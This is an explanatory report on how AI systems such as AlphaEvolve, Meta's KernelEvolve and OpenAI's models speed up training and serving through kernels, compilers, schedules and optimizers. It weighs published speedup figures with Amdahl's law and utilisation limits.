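# AI systems that speed up their own training: kernels, compilers, optimizers and schedules

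## What happens in a training run, and where an AI system can speed it up

Training sets the weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running examples through the model and correcting its errors. For a large language model, this takes weeks on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. The first phase of training Reflection AI's model Beam took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The speed of such a run depends on software and hardware that engineers tune by hand, and AI systems can now do part of that tuning.

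A self-applied gain is an improvement that an AI system makes to the process that trains it or its successors. In the strict case, the model that makes the improvement belongs to the same family as the model being trained. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, runs on Gemini models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the agent found a rule that made one kind of operation in Gemini's training 23% faster and shortened the whole training by 1%. In the broad case, some other AI system or learned tool makes the improvement. An example would be a small neural network that shortens a language model's training by predicting which software settings will run fastest. Gains in the strict case can compound, meaning that one gain makes later gains larger or quicker, because a better Gemini can go back into AlphaEvolve. In the broad example, the faster training does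 not improve the small network.

### One training step

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step starts with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book on training with GPU clusters, gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the usual batch size for recent language models. A program called the data loader reads the batch from storage and sends it to the accelerators. If the loader falls behind, these expensive accelerators sit idle, so Beam's loader used 16 parallel threads to fetch text before it was needed.

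In the forward pass, the model's layers process the batch and produce a probability for every possible next token at each position in the text. A loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the token that actually came next. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which describes how a small change in that weight would change the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

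Most of the time in both passes goes to a few operations, above all matrix multiplication and attention (the operation that relates each token to the others). A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on an accelerator. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* that kernel quality often matters more to a system's speed than the chip's peak rating. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds because the chip has to move numbers from memory to its arithmetic units before it can multiply them. Large matrices do not fit into the chip's small fast memory, so the kernel divides them into blocks, a technique called tiling. If the blocks are badly chosen, the same data has to be moved from slow memory to fast memory repeatedly. Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *How to Scale Your Model*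 (2025) that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily end up running at a tenth of that speed when memory transfers slow it down.

Engineers write kernels by hand for the operations that matter most and leave much of the rest to a compiler, software that translates the model's code into instructions for the accelerator. A compiler can fuse several small operations into one, so that intermediate results don't have to be written to slow memory and read back. The Beam team used PyTorch's compiler to do this. Both kernels and compilers have settings, and autotuning tries many of them and keeps the fastest. Yu and colleagues describe a weakness of autotuning, which is that people must first define the range of options it searches. A language model that writes code can propose options outside that range.

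The chip's design can be improved too, but much more slowly. Austin and colleagues note that designers have to predict what algorithms will look like when the chips arrive, often two or three years later. Any speedup from a better design therefore benefits a successor to the model that helped find it.

The accelerators also have to exchange results. In the simplest arrangement, each one holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, so each computes different gradients. An operation called all-reduce then averages the gradients across all the chips. A naive program starts this exchange only after the backward pass, which leaves the arithmetic units idle until the exchange finishes. But the backward pass computes the last layer's gradients first, so a better program sends those while the chips are still working on the earlier layers. A model that does not fit on one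 chip also has to be split across chips. One way is to assign successive groups of layers to successive groups of chips. The later groups are then idle at the start of each batch, until the forward pass reaches them, and again at the end, while the backward pass finishes in the earlier groups. The earlier groups are idle between their forward and backward work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates this idle time at roughly 15 to 25% with four such groups.

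The step ends when the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, changes every weight a little. The learning rate sets how large the changes are. Unlike work on the earlier stages, which aims to make each step faster, a better optimizer can reduce the number of steps the model needs to reach a given quality, even if each step takes as long as before or longer.

### Three kinds of schedule

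"Schedule" has three meanings in this field, and reports of AI-made gains use all of them.

A job schedule determines which machine runs which job. It affects how many jobs a data centre can run and how fast each one runs, since neighbouring chips communicate faster than distant ones. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, random placement can make a job two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Reflection AI wrote its own job scheduler for Beam. The scheduler kept the chips that exchange the most data in the same rack and gave the main job only 64 of each rack's 72 GPUs, leaving spares to replace any that failed.

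An execution schedule is the order of computation and communication inside a run. Sending the last layer's gradients early is a change to the execution schedule, and so is any reordering that shortens the waits in the assembly line. (Compiler engineers also speak of the schedule of a single kernel and mean the order of the loops inside it. That is a matter of kernel tuning.)

A learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. *Function Over Form* (2026), a paper on model architecture, gives a typical schedule in which the rate rises linearly for 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. An AI system that finds a better schedule reduces the number of training steps needed, but not the time each step takes.

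### Why faster inference is not a training gain

Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions, and needs only the forward pass. A kernel that speeds up only inference lowers the cost of serving users but does not shorten the training run. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up both Gemini's training and the attention kernel of a model used for inference at scale.

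Training also involves inference in reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is inference. Beam's reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. It used between 3.9 and 5.4 inference GPUs for every GPU that updated weights, so inference took about 80 to 84% of the chips. A faster inference kernel could make such a run much cheaper, provided it works for the model in training and the trainer can keep up with the extra attempts. Faster inference also helps searches with a coding agent such as AlphaEvolve, which draws thousands of samples from its language models in a search. These effects are indirect, and an inference speedup is evidence of a training gain only once someone has measured the training run.

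### From a part to the whole

The link between the speed of one part and the speed of the whole is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967:

new time / old time = (1 − p) + p/s

Here p is the part's share of the total time before the change, and s is the factor by which the part became faster. If an operation takes 10% of a run and becomes twice as fast, the new time is 0.90 + 0.10/2 = 0.95 of the old, a saving of 5%. Even if the operation took no time, the saving would be only 10%. A second doubling saves only 2.6% of the shorter run, because the operation now takes 5 of the remaining 95 units of time, so saving another 5% requires speeding up other parts of the run.

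A "25% speedup" in a kernel is ambiguous. The kernel may do 25% more work per second, which cuts its running time by 20%, or it may take 25% less time, which means it does 33% more work per second.

The formula also assumes that the parts run one after another, but in a well-arranged run they overlap. One of Beam's kernels did normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model, and it took up so much of each chip that the communication code running alongside it had too little left. The engineers replaced it with a faster kernel that left enough of the chip free, and the time per step fell by 10%. Some of that saving was communication time, which an estimate based on the normalisation kernel's own share would have missed. The formula can also overestimate a saving, because speeding up a transfer that already runs entirely during computation saves no time. Amdahl's law is therefore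 good for a first estimate, but finding the effect on a complete run requires timing complete steps before and after the change.

### Hardware utilisation and its ceiling

How much is there left to gain? Hardware utilisation gives a rough answer. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves, and the usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), where a FLOP is one addition or multiplication:

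MFU = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) / peak operations per second

Training on one token takes about six operations for each weight in use, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its weights per token, so each token takes about 140 billion operations. The team put each GPU's peak at 2,250 trillion operations per second, which would be enough for about 16,000 tokens per second. In steady running, each GPU reached 21% of that peak, or about 3,400 tokens per second.

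Utilisation limits how much a better kernel or execution schedule can speed up a run. If the arithmetic stays the same, a run at 40% of peak can become at most 1/0.40 = 2.5 times as fast. For Beam's 21%, the limit is about 4.8 times. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a smaller model, also reports an average of about 21%, with 31% in the best stretches. Both runs are well short of the 40% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends as a target.

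No training run reaches the rated peak of its hardware. Nvidia rates its H100 GPU at 989 trillion operations per second, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, cites 794.5 trillion as the most that matrix multiplication achieves on it in practice. The study's training runs averaged 558 trillion, which is 56% of the rated peak and 70% of the practical one. Better code could therefore have made those runs at most about 1.4 times as fast, rather than the 1.8 times implied by the rated peak.

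Model design also affects utilisation. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. This routing adds communication. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), mean utilisation fell from 35.7% with a single expert to 22.0% with 32, though the paper attributes these figures to its implementation rather than to an inherent limit. Low utilisation may therefore be a side effect of a design that reduces the arithmetic needed.

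Automated tuning can recover some unused computing capacity. In *InfraRSI* (2026), an automated system for tuning training infrastructure raised mean utilisation from 17.4% to 30.0% across four training workloads. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, ended above 43%, while a mixture-of-experts model on 16 GPUs reached only 13.2%, despite running 1.51 times as fast as before. The timings cover only the 11th to the 30th weight update, so they provide little evidence about performance over a run of several weeks, during which failures occur.

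Beam's first phase had 103 recoveries from interruptions, and only 77% of its calendar time went into steps that the final model kept. Slow restarts also pulled average utilisation down from 21% to 18%. The run as a whole therefore probably used around 14% (77% × 18%) of the arithmetic its chips could in theory have delivered. Before the last fifth of the steps, the team relaunched the job with fixes for checkpoints, alerts and fault detection, and the share of productive time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. That is about 26% more progress per day, more than twice the gain from the normalisation kernel. An AI system that only writes kernels would have missed this gain, because it didn't come from faster arithmetic.

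Utilisation figures can be misleading because there are two ways to count the work. Many runs save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and computing them again in the backward pass. Hardware counters include this repeated work. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) leaves it out, so MFU translates directly into training speed, as Google explains in its benchmarks of the TPU v4. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports a run on 256 GPUs that showed 26% utilisation by MFU and 34% by hardware counters, largely because of recomputation.

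The other convention concerns the peak, which depends on the number format. Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that a run with 4-bit numbers can exceed 100% of the peak for the usual 16-bit numbers. The ceiling holds for a fixed amount of arithmetic in a fixed format. Shorter numbers raise the ceiling, and a better optimizer reduces the amount of arithmetic needed.

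### Four units of gain

Developers and researchers report how much an AI system speeds up its own training in four ways: the time a kernel takes, the time a whole run takes, the compute needed to reach equal quality, and the time engineers spend. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule reportedly reduced both kernel time and run time, and Novikov and colleagues say it also cut months of engineering to days.

How much a faster kernel shortens a training run depends on the kernel's share of the run time, which varies with the model, the chip and the number of chips. Savings in compute at equal quality are no easier to convert into run time, because a new method can also change how long each step takes. Suppose a new optimizer reaches the same quality in 10% fewer steps, but each step takes 5% longer. The run then takes 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945 of the old time, a saving of 5.5% rather than 10%. Shorter number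 formats make each step faster, but the model may need more steps or end up worse, so a figure for run time means little unless somebody has also checked the quality of the result.

Engineers' time cannot be converted into the other units at a fixed rate. A given kernel makes a training run equally fast whether it took days to find or months to write by hand. Finding it sooner lets more runs use it, but whether the next gain also comes sooner depends on what the engineers do with the months they saved.

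## AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary coding agent in which language models repeatedly edit a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best-scoring versions become the basis for the next edits. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025 as the successor to FunSearch, a 2023 agent. FunSearch could evolve one function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from small language models and tests that finished within 20 minutes on one CPU. AlphaEvolve works on files up to hundreds of lines long and, according to Novikov and colleagues, needs only thousands of samples. It can also test a candidate for hours on many accelerators in parallel, so it can time code on the same kind of chip that trains Gemini.

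### How the search works

People set up the search. An engineer supplies a complete starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, the automatic test that checks a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others that serve as inspiration.
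2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and a set of instructions. Engineers can add background material such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each of which quotes a passage of the parent program and gives a replacement for it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, where later rounds can draw on them.

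Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model's reply increases the number of blocks from three to six and switches to a different optimizer. AlphaEvolve would then train the changed classifier and record its accuracy.

The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and produces many candidate programs, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but occasionally produces a better one. Many candidates are useless, so engineers can arrange the tests in order of difficulty and run the harder ones only on programs that do well on the easier ones.

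Besides the current best program, the database keeps programs that score poorly now but might lead to better ones. To do this, it uses ideas from two older methods of evolutionary search, one that keeps the best program of each of many types and one that lets several populations evolve separately.

AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. This rules out many scientific problems but not kernel optimization, since a computer can run a kernel and time it.

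### The tiling rule

Google's engineers write Gemini's training code in JAX, a library for numerical computing, and write custom kernels in a JAX extension called Pallas. One of these kernels multiplies a matrix A by a matrix B. It loads an M-by-N block of A and an N-by-P block of B, multiplies them, and adds the result to an M-by-P block of the output, repeating this until it has covered both matrices. A tiling rule sets M, N and P based on the shapes of the two matrices.

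Larger blocks reduce traffic to slow memory. If M, N and P are all 512, the chip uses each number it loads in 512 multiplications. With 16-bit inputs and 32-bit running totals, the three blocks take up about 2 megabytes. Doubling every side lets the chip use each number twice as often but quadruples the memory to 8 megabytes. Whether that fits depends on what else must be in fast memory, including data for any operations that engineers have fused into the kernel. The block sizes also have to suit the chip's multiplication unit, which handles some shapes more efficiently than others.

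Before AlphaEvolve, Google's engineers could choose the sizes by running an autotuner, which has to search again whenever a researcher changes an input's shape, or by writing a general rule by hand, which takes deep knowledge of both the kernel and the chip. Novikov and colleagues wanted a rule that would work for any shape without a new search, so they used AlphaEvolve to improve the one Google's experts had written.

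They collected input shapes automatically from people who were using the kernel. Half of the shapes went into the search, and the team held back the other half to test whether the finished rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. The evaluator ran the kernel on real TPUs with the block sizes that each candidate rule chose, and the score was the running time. AlphaEvolve could change only the block sizes, so no candidate could make the kernel calculate the wrong product. (A different order of additions can change the rounding slightly.)

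Google put the new rule into production. Novikov and colleagues report an average kernel speedup of 23% over the experts' rule. The 1% saving in training time would be about five hours on a run as long as the first phase of Beam's training.

The search also reportedly cut months of engineering to days, though Novikov and colleagues put the human effort at "weeks" in Google DeepMind's announcement of the system. They don't explain either estimate, or say whether the days include the time engineers needed to write the evaluator and collect the shapes. The saving in labour is therefore much less certain than the saving in kernel time.

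The baseline for the 23% is demanding, because the experts' rule was already in use. However, the comparison leaves out the autotuner, which might find still better block sizes by searching each shape separately. Without the autotuner's result, it is hard to know how much room for improvement the new rule left.

A search of this kind may also overfit its test. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four other evolutionary coding frameworks on mathematical problems and programming contests. They re-scored the contest programs on private tests not used in the search, and found that two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. One program that had improved on the public tests lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones. Google's held-out shapes are the right protection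 against this, but Novikov and colleagues report a single average for all kernels, without a separate result for the held-out half. The reduction in Gemini's training time is some evidence that the rule also works outside the search.

### What 23% and 1% imply

Google has not published the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but Amdahl's law gives an estimate. The fraction of total training time saved equals the kernel's original share of that time multiplied by the fraction of kernel time saved.

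If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the old speed, the kernel's running time falls by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, and

kernel's share = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

If it means that the kernel takes 23% less time, then

kernel's share = 0.01 / 0.23 ≈ 4.3%

Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 4 to 5% of Gemini's training time, and the new rule has already saved 1 percentage point of that. Another 23% improvement to the same kernel would save about 0.8% of the shortened run.

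These shares are rough. A reported saving of 1% could be from 0.5 to 1.5% before rounding, which would put the kernel's share between about 2 and 8%. The 23% is also an average, and if the shapes that take up the most training time improved by less than that, the kernel's share must be higher than the estimate.

A bigger uncertainty is how Novikov and colleagues got the 1% figure. They don't say whether they timed complete training steps with the old and the new rule or multiplied the kernel's gain by its known share of the run. If they multiplied, the 1% is a prediction, and overlap between computation and communication could make it too high.

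### Data centres, chips and compilers

AlphaEvolve has also improved other parts of Google's computing systems, but most of these gains don't shorten Gemini's training in any way that Google has measured.

The earliest is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half of its processors are idle, and engineers call the idle part stranded. An early version of AlphaEvolve found a formula that reduces this waste:

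score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the CPU a job needs divided by the CPU the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, and the last two favour machines on which the job would take the same share of the free CPU as of the free memory.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 10 processors and 40 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.2 and scores −2.4. Another machine has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, so c = 0.5, m = 0.1 and the score is −5.8. Two such jobs would use up the second machine's free processors and strand 64 gigabytes of its memory.

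The evidence for this rule is stronger than the evidence for the tiling rule's effect on training. Novikov and colleagues first scored candidates in a simulator that replays historical snapshots of Google's workloads and machines. They then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads that were not used in the search, introduced it across the whole fleet, and measured the result again. These measurements matched the simulator's results, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources. They report that it had been in production for more than a year by May 2025.

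The formula has no term for accelerators, so it is unclear how much of the 0.7% helps to train models. Some of it may help indirectly, for example by freeing ordinary machines to prepare training data. The 0.7% should not be added to the 1%, because the first is a share of Google's total capacity and the second is a share of a training run's time.

The largest kernel gain in the white paper came from an effort to speed up inference. Google's compiler, XLA, translates the code around FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, into a series of increasingly detailed intermediate versions. AlphaEvolve edited those versions directly for a model that Google runs at scale on GPUs. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The team checked each change against the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that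 the final version was correct for every possible input. The white paper reports no training run that used the result.

Chip design could affect training, but with a long delay. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the description of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, removing unnecessary bits from the circuit to reduce its area and power use. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. However, the synthesis tools that turn such descriptions into circuits found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find the change earlier in the design process.

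AlphaEvolve has also produced rules for compilers, which roughly matched those of human experts but didn't beat them. Slides from LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, cover two well-studied problems in compiling ordinary software. One is inlining, in which the compiler copies a short function into the place that calls it. AlphaEvolve's first attempt was 33% worse than the hand-written rules, and its final one was 0.2% worse. The other is register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in a processor's fastest storage, where the gap narrowed from 0.55% to 0.15%.

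The same slides include preliminary work on XLA, the compiler used by JAX programs such as Gemini's training code. AlphaEvolve used a cost model (an estimate of the resources each version of a program would need) to develop rules for rewriting a program's operations, and these were 7% better than manual rules. Its solution to the problem of splitting a model across chips ranked fourth when compared with those of 20 teams from an earlier Google contest. This work is closer to training, and the splitting problem included fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains further on a smaller set of examples. But the slides contain no timing of a large training run.

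### The 2026 update and Klarna's doubled speed

A year after its announcement, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next TPUs. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. This may or may not be the 2025 circuit, which was described in the white paper as a simple rewrite. They give no figures for the circuit's speed, area or power use, so its effect on training cannot be estimated.

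AlphaEvolve also found better cache replacement policies, the rules that decide which data a computer drops from its fast memory when it needs space. The search took two days, while such work had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also cut redundant writes in Google's Spanner database by 20% and the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%. These savings are useful to Google, but the update doesn't connect them to Gemini's training time.

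According to the update, the payments company Klarna, a customer, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, add that the search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites". The software company Schrödinger reports a roughly fourfold speedup in training and running models of the forces between atoms.

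Klarna gained much more than Google, probably mainly because AlphaEvolve could change the design of Klarna's model. For Gemini, it could change only the block sizes of one kernel, which limited the possible saving to about 5%. Klarna's code may also have had more room for improvement than a kernel that Google's specialists had already tuned. Neither company gives enough detail to check these explanations, and the figures come from posts that promote the product.

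The faster pipeline trains Klarna's model, not Gemini, so Klarna's gain is not self-applied and can't lead to a better AlphaEvolve.

### How quickly the loop runs

Novikov and colleagues call the gains from the loop between Gemini and AlphaEvolve "moderate" and say that the feedback takes "on the order of months". The search for the tiling rule took only days, so most of the delay must come from other stages, presumably training a new Gemini and moving AlphaEvolve to it. A faster search would therefore do little to shorten the loop.

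There is some evidence that a stronger model makes AlphaEvolve better. In one experiment, the team replaced its mixture of models with a single small one and had AlphaEvolve search for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. The results were clearly worse. The team didn't repeat this comparison on kernels, where a stronger model might help less because finding good block sizes depends largely on the evaluator.

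The other half of the loop, from faster training to a better AlphaEvolve, is weaker. A training run that takes 1% less time produces the same Gemini slightly sooner or more cheaply. AlphaEvolve benefits only if Google uses the saving to make the model better, such as by training it for longer. Novikov and colleagues suggest connecting the two more directly by training the next base models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current ones. They expect this would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too, but they present it as a next step and report no results.

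### What the search cost

Whether the tiling rule was worth finding depends on how much work and computing the search took. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) asked the team to publish the human time, the number of attempts with different settings and the computing resources behind its results, for failures as well as successes. He made this request after discussing the mathematical results. He wrote separately that the infrastructure gains seemed impressive to him, but that he did not claim expertise in the area and "not enough information is given" to evaluate them in depth. Davis also noted that AlphaEvolve has many settings, and that outsiders could not know how much experience and experimentation it had taken to get them right.

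The unreported failures make it hard to judge how much further AlphaEvolve could speed up Gemini's training. If the team tried one kernel and saved 1%, many other kernels may offer similar gains, but if it tried fifty and reported the best, there may be little left to find.

The computing time used by the search also counts against the saving, although it was probably small in this case. The first phase of Beam's training used about 3.2 million GPU-hours, so a 1% saving would be about 32,000 GPU-hours. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours on a single candidate, and if those were GPU-hours, about 320 such candidates would use up the saving. Timing a matrix multiplication takes far less than 100 compute-hours, and Google can reuse the tiling rule in later training runs. The search for the rule very likely saved more computing time than it used, but the same can't be assumed for a search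 that has to train a model to test each candidate.

Pelleriti and colleagues found that such searches can waste effort. In the systems they studied, about 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical constants, using a conventional method and 24 tests per program. Thirteen of the tuned programs matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

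An ordinary tuner might therefore have improved the experts' tiling rule just as much, but the evidence is inconclusive because it comes from other systems and other kinds of problem. Outsiders also can't check whether AlphaEvolve's rule contains a new idea or only better constants, because Novikov and colleagues print the Borg formula but not the tiling rule.

Google has since published some of this information for other uses of AlphaEvolve. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius cite Klarna's 6,000 candidates and report that the retailer Coolblue needed about 200 iterations to reduce the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5%. Neither their post nor the May 2026 update gives a comparable count for the Gemini kernel.

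Newer results for Gemini's training are just as hard to find. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, December 2025) repeated the 23% and 1% figures from seven months earlier. The two posts from 2026 cover many new applications but give no figure for Gemini's training time. Google may have made further gains without announcing them, since details of how it trains Gemini are commercially valuable.

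## Reports from other AI developers

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company MiniMax have also described using AI models to work on their infrastructure. Meta reports a much larger gain in training speed than Google's 1%, but the model being trained ranks advertisements and can't write kernels itself. OpenAI's models have worked on their own software, but OpenAI has measured gains only in inference. Anthropic and MiniMax mostly describe help with running and debugging training jobs, which is hard to express as a speedup.

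Meta's KernelEvolve system uses a language model to write and test kernels. The paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) explains why Meta built it, and an engineering post, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), gives the result for training. Three OpenAI posts cover the work of the company's models and its coding agent, Codex: *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) and *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026). The Claude examples come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last row of the table comes from MiniMax's announcement of its M2.7 model.

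| Case | What changed | Which model changed it | Check | Baseline | Training or inference | In production? | End-to-end figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: ads model on Meta's own chips | Kernels | Unnamed language model | Automatic comparison with reference code | Unknown | Training | Yes | Over 25% more throughput |
| Meta: ads model on Nvidia GPUs | Kernels | Unnamed language model | Automatic comparison with reference code | Compiler and vendor-library kernels | Inference | Yes | Over 60% more throughput |
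| OpenAI: GPT‑5.3‑Codex | Debugging of its own training run | Early versions of the same model | Unknown | None | Training | Yes | None |
| OpenAI: GPT‑5.5 | Rule for splitting requests within a chip | Codex | Unknown | Fixed number of chunks | Inference | Yes | Over 20% faster token generation |
| OpenAI: GPT‑5.6 kernels | Kernels and other parts of the forward pass | GPT‑5.6 Sol | Verification tools, including FpSan | Unknown | Inference | Yes | 20% lower serving cost |
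| OpenAI: GPT‑5.6 draft model | Small model that speeds up text generation | GPT‑5.6 Sol | Unknown | Unknown | Inference | Apparently | Over 15% more efficient token generation |
| Anthropic: crashing jobs | A debugging flag | Claude, version unknown | Claude reproduced the crash and tested the fix | Estimate of human working time | Training | Yes | None |
| MiniMax: M2.7 | Code and settings around a model | M2.7 | Internal tests | Unknown | Inference | Unknown | 30% better test results, not a speedup |

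### Meta's kernels for advertising models

Meta often has more than 1,500 models in use to choose which ads people see. The models run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on Meta's own accelerator, MTIA. A kernel that is fast on one of these chips may be slow on another or not run at all, so engineers have to write a separate version for each. *KernelEvolve* estimates that each version takes an expert two to eight weeks, and new chips arrive every 12 to 18 months.

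An engineer gives KernelEvolve an operation, a chip and a performance goal. As in AlphaEvolve, a language model writes candidate kernels, and an evaluator times them and checks their output against a reference version's. KernelEvolve also measures where each kernel loses time. If a candidate spends too long waiting for memory, for example, the system looks up documentation about that chip's memory and adds it to the next prompt. It can also vary how much of the search history the model sees, so that the model builds on the attempts that led to a candidate, compares it with competing versions, or starts afresh when the search is stuck. The search stops when a kernel meets the goal, the budget runs out or progress stalls.

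The documentation is especially important for MTIA. Because the chip is proprietary, no public language model has trained on code for it. Meta's engineers therefore load manuals, instruction lists and known tuning methods into a database, which the system consults as it works.

The new kernels raised the training throughput of one ads model on MTIA by more than 25%. A 25% increase cuts the time for the same amount of training by 20% (1/1.25 = 0.8). If the parts of the run don't overlap, Amdahl's law implies that the replaced kernels took up at least 20% of the old time. The one kernel AlphaEvolve tuned probably took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Much of the gap between the 25% gain on MTIA and AlphaEvolve's 1% may therefore come from how much of the run each system could change.

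The baseline may also explain some of the gap. For the 60% gain in inference on Nvidia GPUs, Meta used a demanding baseline, a model that already ran with PyTorch's compiler and vendor libraries. Meta doesn't say whether the baseline for the 25% gain in training was similarly optimized. Operations that lack a kernel for a new chip run on a CPU or through unoptimized code, so part of the 25% could be an improvement over code that no expert had tuned. Google's tiling rule, by contrast, improved on a rule that experts had written. The paper's highest figure, a speedup of up to 17 times over PyTorch baselines, is also hard to interpret because it is the best case.

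For some operations, having a correct kernel at all matters more than having a fast one. Meta's ads models use more than 200 kinds of operation to prepare their input. If the accelerator has no kernel for one of them, Meta may have to move that work to separate CPU servers. In one MTIA deployment, this raised 99th-percentile latency from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A system that writes the missing kernels in hours could let Meta start using a new chip sooner. That might help training as well, though Meta measured the delay only for serving.

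KernelEvolve is an example of the broad case, because the ads model that trains faster does not write the next kernels. But Meta also describes two ways the system improves itself. It saves successful tuning methods in its database, where later searches can find them. Meta also uses records of past searches to train smaller kernel-writing models, rewarding them for the measured speed of their kernels. These models are meant to find good kernels in fewer steps and so produce better training data for the next round.

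Meta calls this a "compounding flywheel". If it works as described, one search makes the next one quicker, which is true compounding. However, Meta publishes neither the number of search steps before and after nor a comparison between successive generations of the smaller models. Meta also says that early users do the hardest exploration and later users start much closer to the optimum, so later searches may be shorter partly because there is less left to gain.

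### OpenAI's models and the cost of serving them

Before GPT‑5.5, OpenAI split the requests on each accelerator into a fixed number of chunks and shared these among the chip's computing cores. A fixed number suits some mixtures of long and short requests but leaves cores idle with others. Codex analysed several weeks of real traffic and wrote rules that adapt the division to the requests, which made token generation over 20% faster. OpenAI doesn't say whether engineers had already tried a simple adaptive rule, so dropping the fixed number may have contributed as much to the gain as the particular rules Codex wrote.

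GPT‑5.6 Sol, the largest model of the next generation, had the wider task of looking for calculations in the forward pass that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. It also rewrote production kernels, which OpenAI says it did "autonomously". OpenAI had trained it to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two GPU programming languages that the company maintains, and checked the results with verification software such as the open-source tool FpSan. Serving costs fell by 20% through many changes combined, so it is impossible to tell how much the rewritten kernels contributed.

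GPT‑5.6 Sol also worked on speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, that pass produces several tokens. GPT‑5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its own draft model. It also launched the draft model's training and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. Token generation became more than 15% more efficient.

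GPT‑5.6 Sol therefore designed and supervised a real training run, although of a small model. OpenAI measured how much the finished draft model helps with serving, but gave no figures for how quickly or cheaply it was trained, or for any effect on training the next large model.

This effect is possible in reinforcement learning, where generating attempts took at least 80% of Beam's chips. If that generation became 15% more efficient, the same work would need 0.20 + 0.80/1.15 = 0.896 of the old number of chips, a saving of about 10%. But a draft model tuned to the finished GPT‑5.6 may predict less accurately for a model whose weights are still changing. The rewritten kernels may not carry over either, because, as Meta points out, the best kernel for a training batch differs from the best one for an inference request.

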